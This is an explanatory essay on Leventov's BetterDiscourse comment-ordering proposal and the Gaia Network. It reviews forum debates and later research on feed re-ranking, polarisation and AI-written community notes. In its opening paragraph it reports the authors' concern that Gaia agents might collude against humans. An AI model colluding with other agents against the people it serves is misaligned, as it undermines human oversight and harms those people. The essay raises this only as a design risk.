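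Leventov and Kaufmann themselves also raised the risk that Gaia agents might collude against humans, although they believed that good design could make this very unlikely. They added that competition to build better agents could push developers towards the powerful general-purpose AI that the plan was supposed to limit. They thought this might be an extra risk compared with Davidad's proposal.

Even if the whole argument is right, it gives little reason to choose comment ordering in particular. Any successful app could serve as a first step, and a farm model would contribute facts that are easier to check. BetterDiscourse might add knowledge of what people believe and value, which the safety checks would need, but Leventov promised to keep readers' states on their own devices.

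### Steven asks for one concrete case

A commenter named Steven found the plan "very confusing" and asked for made-up examples of Gaia agents. When Leventov listed some, Steven asked why people couldn't build all of them already, without having heard of Gaia. Leventov largely agreed. He wrote that joining a nearly empty network would bring little or no advantage, so he personally favoured building the apps first.

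Steven then asked for a story about one person building one AI tool, with a specific cost that the Gaia Network would remove. He had tried to read everything the authors linked to and could not invent one himself. He said it would be even better if someone who had built such a tool confirmed that the cost was real.

Kaufmann answered that Digital Gaia had talked to people in farming, climate and conservation and concluded that projects in these fields received far too little money because funders could not verify their effects. A buyer of carbon credits might ask why a program assumed that a hectare had captured a certain amount of carbon, or why it recommended soybeans and alfalfa instead of maize alone. Kaufmann said existing systems were closed and could not give a trustworthy answer. Farms on an open network would supply estimates that others could compare, and the estimates would become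 more reliable as more farms joined.

Leventov imagined a start-up with an app for planning family meals. It wants to sell anonymised data to hedge funds that trade food shares, but it must negotiate with each one and has no principled way to set a price. The Gaia Network would find buyers and work out a fair price. He conceded that this sounded just like Numerai Signals, an existing service, but said the network would also serve food companies and public health agencies.

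Kaufmann's answer is stronger because it concerns a real company and a cost that its customers recognised. But it is much better evidence for the value of an open network for farms than for the value of connecting farms with everything else. Leventov's example depends on automatic pricing, which the pilot had not validated.

The BetterDiscourse proposal contains a case closer to what Steven wanted. Leventov expected platforms such as Substack to buy reactions from BetterDiscourse users, so that people who had used the extension would get good recommendations from their first day on the platform. With a shared protocol, each platform wouldn't need to make a separate deal, but an ordinary file format for exporting reactions might do the same.

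### Would anyone adopt it?

Agustín Covarrubias wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he remained deeply sceptical after spending about two hours on the two Gaia posts. He doubted that the project would spread beyond a few niche users, since it required businesses, scientists and individuals to change how they made decisions before AI became dangerous. He argued that most scientists barely knew Bayesian methods and had little reason to join a network that offered them nothing yet. He also asked why companies developing advanced AI would agree to use it.

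Leventov was "in complete agreement" that the plan was extremely ambitious and unlikely to succeed. He called the shortage of early users a huge problem, though he expected later users to be much easier to convince. AI tools would have to do most of the technical work. He thought anyone sceptical of Gaia should be more sceptical of Davidad's proposal, because it depended even more on such tools and used mathematics that far fewer scientists had heard of.

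He also argued that something like the Gaia Network would emerge "pretty much 'by default'" once enough AI agents planned with explicit models of the world, because combining those models would be so beneficial. Covarrubias replied that the argument relied on many hidden premises, and that a convincing early product would persuade him more.

Leventov did not have much of an answer to why AI companies would use the approach. He suggested that they might come to believe it was safe, or that economic pressure might force them to use it. He also said that every AI safety plan faced the same question. That may be true, but the question is a bigger problem for a plan whose safety benefits depend on how much of the economy takes part.

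### Personal agents

Leventov returned to the shortage of users in a June 2025 essay, "Personal agents". He argued that new institutions for the age of AI would remain prototypes until many individuals had AI agents that could take part in them. One of his examples of people working on such institutions was Gaia Lab, a research group that Kaufmann and others had formed to develop the network. He thought that businesses already had good reasons to adopt AI, but that individuals had almost no incentive to use it in their social and political lives.

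Leventov did not expect the large AI companies to fill this gap. He thought their agents would book holidays, but letting an agent represent its owner in a political assembly would be risky for the company and bring in no money. He wanted people to run open-source agents that they controlled themselves.

Leventov believed the earlier movement to get people to host their own email and calendars had failed after about 20 years because it offered few practical benefits, so personal agents would have to be more useful than commercial ones. He estimated that hosting would cost $2 to $3 a month and expected most people to spend well under $10 on the models, while many AI services charged $20. All of a person's agents could share one memory, and a coding agent could customise the others on request. He saw malware in downloaded agents as the main danger and proposed a public directory of agents that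 had passed security checks.

He did not mention comment ordering, but the essay suggests a simpler way to build it. These agents would use ordinary language models with a memory of their owner's conversations, so an agent could try sorting comments without the special training that SociaLLM required, though it would still lack other readers' reactions.

### What became of the projects

Work on Gaia continued as research. From February 2024, Michael Walters worked with Kaufmann and Leventov on how a shared causal model of the world could make AI systems safer. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025), Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a related idea in simulated traffic. Programs called gatekeepers predicted what nearby self-driving cars would do and took over a car's driving when the risk became too high. Traffic became safer even when only a few cars had gatekeepers.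 The experiment measured danger by free energy, so it did not test the payment scheme.

In March 2025, GAIA Lab (2025) described its goal as "systemically safe AI". By July, Gaia Lab (2025) was calling itself a decentralised research group that would establish a protocol for safe communication between models. The protocol was therefore still a plan a year and a half after Leventov and Kaufmann proposed the network. It is unclear whether the lab was still active in 2026.

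BetterDiscourse was apparently never built. Leventov announced no working version on LessWrong, where his latest post as of March 2026 was "Personal agents". His blog, *Engineering Ideas*, has no follow-up either. In 2024 he wrote there mostly about software for business decisions and ways of storing large tables of data.

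## Would it improve discussion, and what does later research show?

BetterDiscourse has no working version, so no experiment can show how it would affect discussion. But since 2024 researchers have used browser extensions to reorder what thousands of people saw on X, Facebook and Reddit, and others have altered or audited comment sections. Their results are relevant to most of the doubts commenters raised in December 2023 and to some Leventov raised himself.

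### Can a model learn one reader from a few dozen reactions?

Leventov told a commenter that this was "currently a hypothesis". He thought the only good way to test it was to train the model and see whether many people found it useful. He was also unsure whether a model could judge a comment's value in isolation. The commenter thought it could not, because the model would have to recognise surprising truths, which they called "kind of AGI-complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI with general human-level intelligence.

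The model only has to predict which button the reader will press, and that is an easier task. But readers also press "Insightful" on false comments, so ordering comments by these predictions would favour plausible errors. The objection therefore still matters to a reader who wants to learn something.

A few dozen reactions may also include few examples of a reader changing their mind, the reaction Leventov cared about most. A reader who does so after one comment in 20 would give 1.5 examples on average in 30 comments, and the chance of giving none is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The model would have to fill the gap with data about similar people.

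Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ways of changing social media feeds, and three of them involved guesses about what people would value:

- One asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. The team did not systematically check these guesses.
- Another compared posts with the user's survey answers on nine political issues. It looked partly for posts the user would disagree with from sources they usually agreed with.
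- The third sampled 50 posts from the user's recent feed and added news on similar topics.

The last two are closest to a reader state built from a few examples. The experiment measured effects on users' attitudes and habits, but not how often the guesses about an individual were right. Matching topics can also identify the subjects someone follows without showing whether a story is new to them.

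Language models have made other parts of the job easier. Leventov planned to train a model to interpret comments, but an ordinary one can now do much of this from a written instruction. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, had GPT-4o label the political stance of 100 comments. It matched the agreed human labels 84% of the time and, after correcting for chance, agreed with them about as well as the two human labellers agreed with each other. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Because people can state what they want, a model has less to infer from their reactions.

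Checking a surprising claim also looks more feasible than it did in 2023. Bots can already write Community Notes that people find helpful, according to Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Finding out what a particular reader already knows is harder, because people rarely write that down.

### Do readers want informative comments?

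Leventov said the project's main risk was that people might read comments mostly to confirm what they already believe. In *Proposal for improving the global online discourse through personalised comment ordering*, he admitted to "leaning into my optimism bias" by planning as if they did not. A commenter replied that preferences can be changed and suggested using peer pressure and incentives, perhaps with public funding.

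Research on what readers upvote is not encouraging. In *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) analysed 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Readers favoured comments that resembled the article and came from elite commenters, while journalists preferred positive, timely and complex ones. The paper also cites a study of the *New York Times*, where only 17.2% of comments appeared on both the readers' and the editors' lists. Readers there liked confrontational comments that matched their views, while editors chose more conciliatory and varied ones. However, the comments people upvote may not be the ones they learn most from.

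*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports a Facebook experiment on how people respond to posts with different comments. Donati and Song worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and showed its posts to about one million users. Some saw a post without comments, and others saw it with two supportive comments, two opposing ones, or one of each, all written by real users. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%, while supportive ones had little effect.

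The extra clicks do not show that people wanted to have their views challenged. The effect was largest in conservative areas, where many readers already agree with a comment attacking the post. In progressive areas the estimates were small and imprecise. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments left Democrats angrier and less curious than Republicans. Donati and Song did not select the comments for insight, though, and readers might have responded better to a polite rebuttal with sources.

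The Prosocial Ranking Challenge asked people directly about their experience, including whether they had recently learned something useful or important on each platform. Across the five systems, the index of their answers fell by a very small 0.038 standard deviations. The drop came mainly from the two partly personalised systems, which added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that a lack of user testing may have caused the drop, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

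People also have to install an extension and keep it. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the team's extension. Of those, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey, although the team paid for surveys. Recruitment cost over $400,000, or about $43 for each person in the final sample. These people had not sought out a better feed, and many were confused about when they would be paid, so people who seek one out might keep an extension longer. But Böwing and Gildersleve note that most users never change a site's default sorting.

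Leventov's worry therefore seems better founded than his optimism, at least for the general public. A smaller group of readers may well want what he proposed, but none of these experiments offered it to them.

### Does changing the order change attitudes?

The clearest evidence that ranking affects attitudes comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in November 2025. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight kinds.

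Nothing changed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In an earlier version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported these changes relative to the control groups:

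| Group | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice as large as the estimates. The team compared the shifts with three or more years of change in American attitudes, but the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the shifts lasted. All the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X in a web browser and already had some political content in their feeds.

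For the group with fewer hostile posts, the extension only reordered the feed. For the other group, it also inserted posts from other participants' feeds, about 11 a day on average.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, and covered Facebook, Reddit and X. Across its five systems, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. The final survey had only 3,739 responses, although the team found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

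Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds or from fewer posts by like-minded sources. Selecting posts by their content seems to work better than selecting them by date or by the source's politics, but the effect is small. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because their extension did not work on phones and could not change what people chose to post.

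These experiments differ from Leventov's proposal in what they changed and in how far they adapted to each user:

| Experiment | What it changed | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Posts on X | Common, though added posts matched the user's politics |
| Stray and colleagues, two systems based on tone | Order of posts and comments | Common |
| Stray and colleagues, posts for both parties | Which posts appeared | Common |
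| Stray and colleagues, news and stereotypes | Which posts appeared | Partly personal |
| Donati and Song | Which comments appeared | Assigned at random |

None of these systems ordered comments differently for each reader. The two systems based on tone come closest. Both moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also moved down insults and moral outrage. Only the system with this penalty reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount, 0.042 standard deviations, although the experiment did not show a reliable difference between the two systems. This result gives some support for using BetterDiscourse's "Combative/Inflaming" reaction as a penalty.

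Leventov mainly wanted people to understand more, and the results on this are disappointing. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on knowledge of the news, even from the system that added news. They showed that an extension of this kind can work, though with limits. Their server returned a new order in half a second, but users waited one or two seconds in total. They could also rearrange only the first batch of items on a page, a problem Leventov had foreseen on YouTube, which loads few comments at once.

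Changing how comments appear may also affect what people write. Böwing and Gildersleve cite a finding that New York Times readers wrote better comments after editors had picked one of theirs. In *Fostering Collective Discourse*, Hong, Doszhan and Seering (2026) gave 38 people a browser extension for grouping and summarising comments under news stories. The participants wrote more comments, but shorter ones. Their discussion was more balanced, but its range of viewpoints was not significantly wider, and they gave less support for their arguments.

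### Could it make polarisation worse?

When a commenter asked for the odds that the tool would make discussion worse, Leventov answered "0%", meaning that the tool itself would not make it worse than existing comment orders do. He argued that the order could do harm only if the training data came from people who had agreed to press "Insightful" when they meant "Combative", and that otherwise it would be useless at worst.

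But this can go wrong without a conspiracy. A reader can sincerely find a one-sided attack insightful, and it can turn a moderate into a partisan. The formula he gave in the same reply rewards a change of mind in any direction. In Donati and Song's survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to Color of Change by 7.2%, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. Ordinary comments from a vocal minority can evidently persuade people, but that isn't evidence that the comments are accurate or fair. The risk may be low, but an estimate of 0% is too confident.

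Leventov's proposal now compares better with existing orders, because platforms have begun to personalise comments for their own purposes. Yan and Wu trained TikTok accounts to look left-wing or right-wing, and compared the comments that 17 of them saw under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election. The accounts saw nearly the same comments, but the order differed considerably on about a quarter of the videos. Looking more closely at five videos, they found preliminary evidence that some accounts saw more comments from their own side. *You See It, They Don't* (2026) found that different users also see different comments on Instagram, though less so under posts from news accounts. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, personalises the order to keep people in the comments for longer. An order based on insight could easily be better than orders like these.

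The first of Leventov's two caveats was that someone might use the same model to build a "filter bubble that works across all websites", putting the comments that most confirm a reader's biases on top, and that many people might use it. Leventov thought people were much more likely to ignore BetterDiscourse. He added that if people were that keen on escapism, other uses of AI, such as artificial romantic partners, would doom humanity anyway.

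However, if readers mostly want their beliefs confirmed, BetterDiscourse will fail for the same reason that the copy will attract users. The copy would also be easy to make, because Leventov wanted the models to be open source and a developer would only need to change how the extension sorts the predicted reactions. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the harm. In the group that saw more hostile posts, the added posts matched the user's own politics, and a week of them made people colder towards the other party.

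His second caveat was that online politics might be the wrong setting. Even with the best ranking, arguing with strangers online about national and global issues might be worse for polarisation than a well-run discussion in a small local community. Leventov set this concern aside because he saw no way back to the old internet and because people have to discuss national politics somewhere. The feed experiments suggest that ranking can help a little in today's networks, but they did not compare those networks with local communities.

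### Would opinion settle at a moderate diversity?

The commenter was not satisfied and asked whether the tool, even if it worked as intended, might make everyone think alike. A society like that could be fragile, like a field planted with a single crop.

Leventov expected some convergence on the most reasonable positions, such as that climate change is real and man-made, but he thought this convergence would limit itself. Once most people in a community agree, most comments contain nothing new to them, so a new theory gets more attention than it would among many competing views, which gives people a reason to come up with one. He therefore expected opinion to settle at "not too homogeneous, not too heterogeneous".

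This is plausible if the ranking rewards novelty alone, but Leventov's sample formula also requires the comment to change the reader's mind, which is hardest when everyone is sure of the same thing. In an invented example, a dissenting comment in such a community has a 0.60 chance of seeming insightful and a 0.01 chance of changing the reader's mind. A small refinement of the shared view has chances of 0.30 and 0.05. Multiplying each pair gives the dissenting comment a score of 0.006 and the refinement 0.015, so the refinement ranks higher and the community stays as it is.

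Even if novelty did win, the next popular idea could be a bad one, and the argument doesn't explain why opinion would settle instead of swinging from one fashion to another. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) suggests that opinion could become more extreme and polarized instead. Its experiments used ranked lists of ten news items on topics such as immigration and vaccination. In one experiment, the rankings changed as people clicked on items. Clicks are a cruder signal than Leventov's reactions, but they created the same kind of feedback loop.

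### Reserving places for different viewpoints

A platform could protect diversity with a rule such as justified representation, which comes from the theory of elections. When *n* readers share a page that highlights *k* comments, the rule applies to any group of at least *n/k* readers who all approve of the same comment. At least one member of the group must approve of one of the highlighted comments.

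With 100 readers and five places, a group needs 20 members to qualify under the rule. If 60 readers think alike, sorting by upvotes could fill all five places with comments they favor and leave the other 40 with nothing they approve of. The rule forbids this whenever 20 of those 40 approve of the same comment. The groups follow from the votes, so nobody has to define them in advance.

Researchers tried the rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where people answer questions and vote on one another's answers. They chose the top eight comments for each question. Choosing by total approval left 18% of participants without a comment they approved of, and adding the rule reduced this to 5%. When they chose comments by approval across political groups, the rule reduced the share from 15% to 4%. Comments chosen with the rule scored almost as well on the original measures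 as those chosen without it. But the researchers re-ranked old data, estimated some of the votes, and did not show the results to readers.

BetterDiscourse has no such safeguard. If a reader's model consistently gives one viewpoint low scores, that viewpoint could appear at the bottom of every page the reader opens. The rule works with any scoring method, so the extension could use it to fill a few places and fill the rest by personal score. This would require pooled votes, and the rule would guarantee only that groups see something they approve of, not that they learn from it.

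### Community notes across the web

Like Leventov's proposal, Forethought's December 2025 sketch is meant to improve what people read on any website, but it keeps the principle he criticised. When someone comes across a questionable claim, a small card would appear with context and links to evidence. AI systems would write these notes, and other models would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find each one helpful, so a note could appear before anyone had rated it. Real ratings would later show whether the predictions were right. The predictions would depend on where the content appears and who is likely to read it there, but not on each reader's beliefs.

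This avoids several difficulties with Leventov's proposal. The system needs no reader state, so it doesn't have to infer one from a few dozen reactions. It also deals directly with misleading claims, which the reactions in his proposal cannot flag. But it can't pick out comments that would teach one reader a great deal and another nothing, and it does little for arguments about values, where there may be no misleading claim to correct.

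Sharing the work between readers also makes it affordable. Forethought estimates that assessing a tweet, and writing a note if it needs one, would cost roughly $0.01 to $0.10. Articles in the *Der Standard* data had about 205 comments on average, so checking all the comments on one article at that rate would cost around $2 to $20. Few people would pay that to read one page, but split among 10,000 readers it is only 0.02 to 0.2 cents each. BetterDiscourse could share the work this way by having a server check each comment once and leaving only the personal sorting to each reader's device.

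Forethought expects adoption to be a bigger obstacle than the technology, because such tools do the most good when they reach many people, and most people won't seek them out. It suggests building them into platforms and browsers that people already use, or offering them first to experts whose work informs everyone else.
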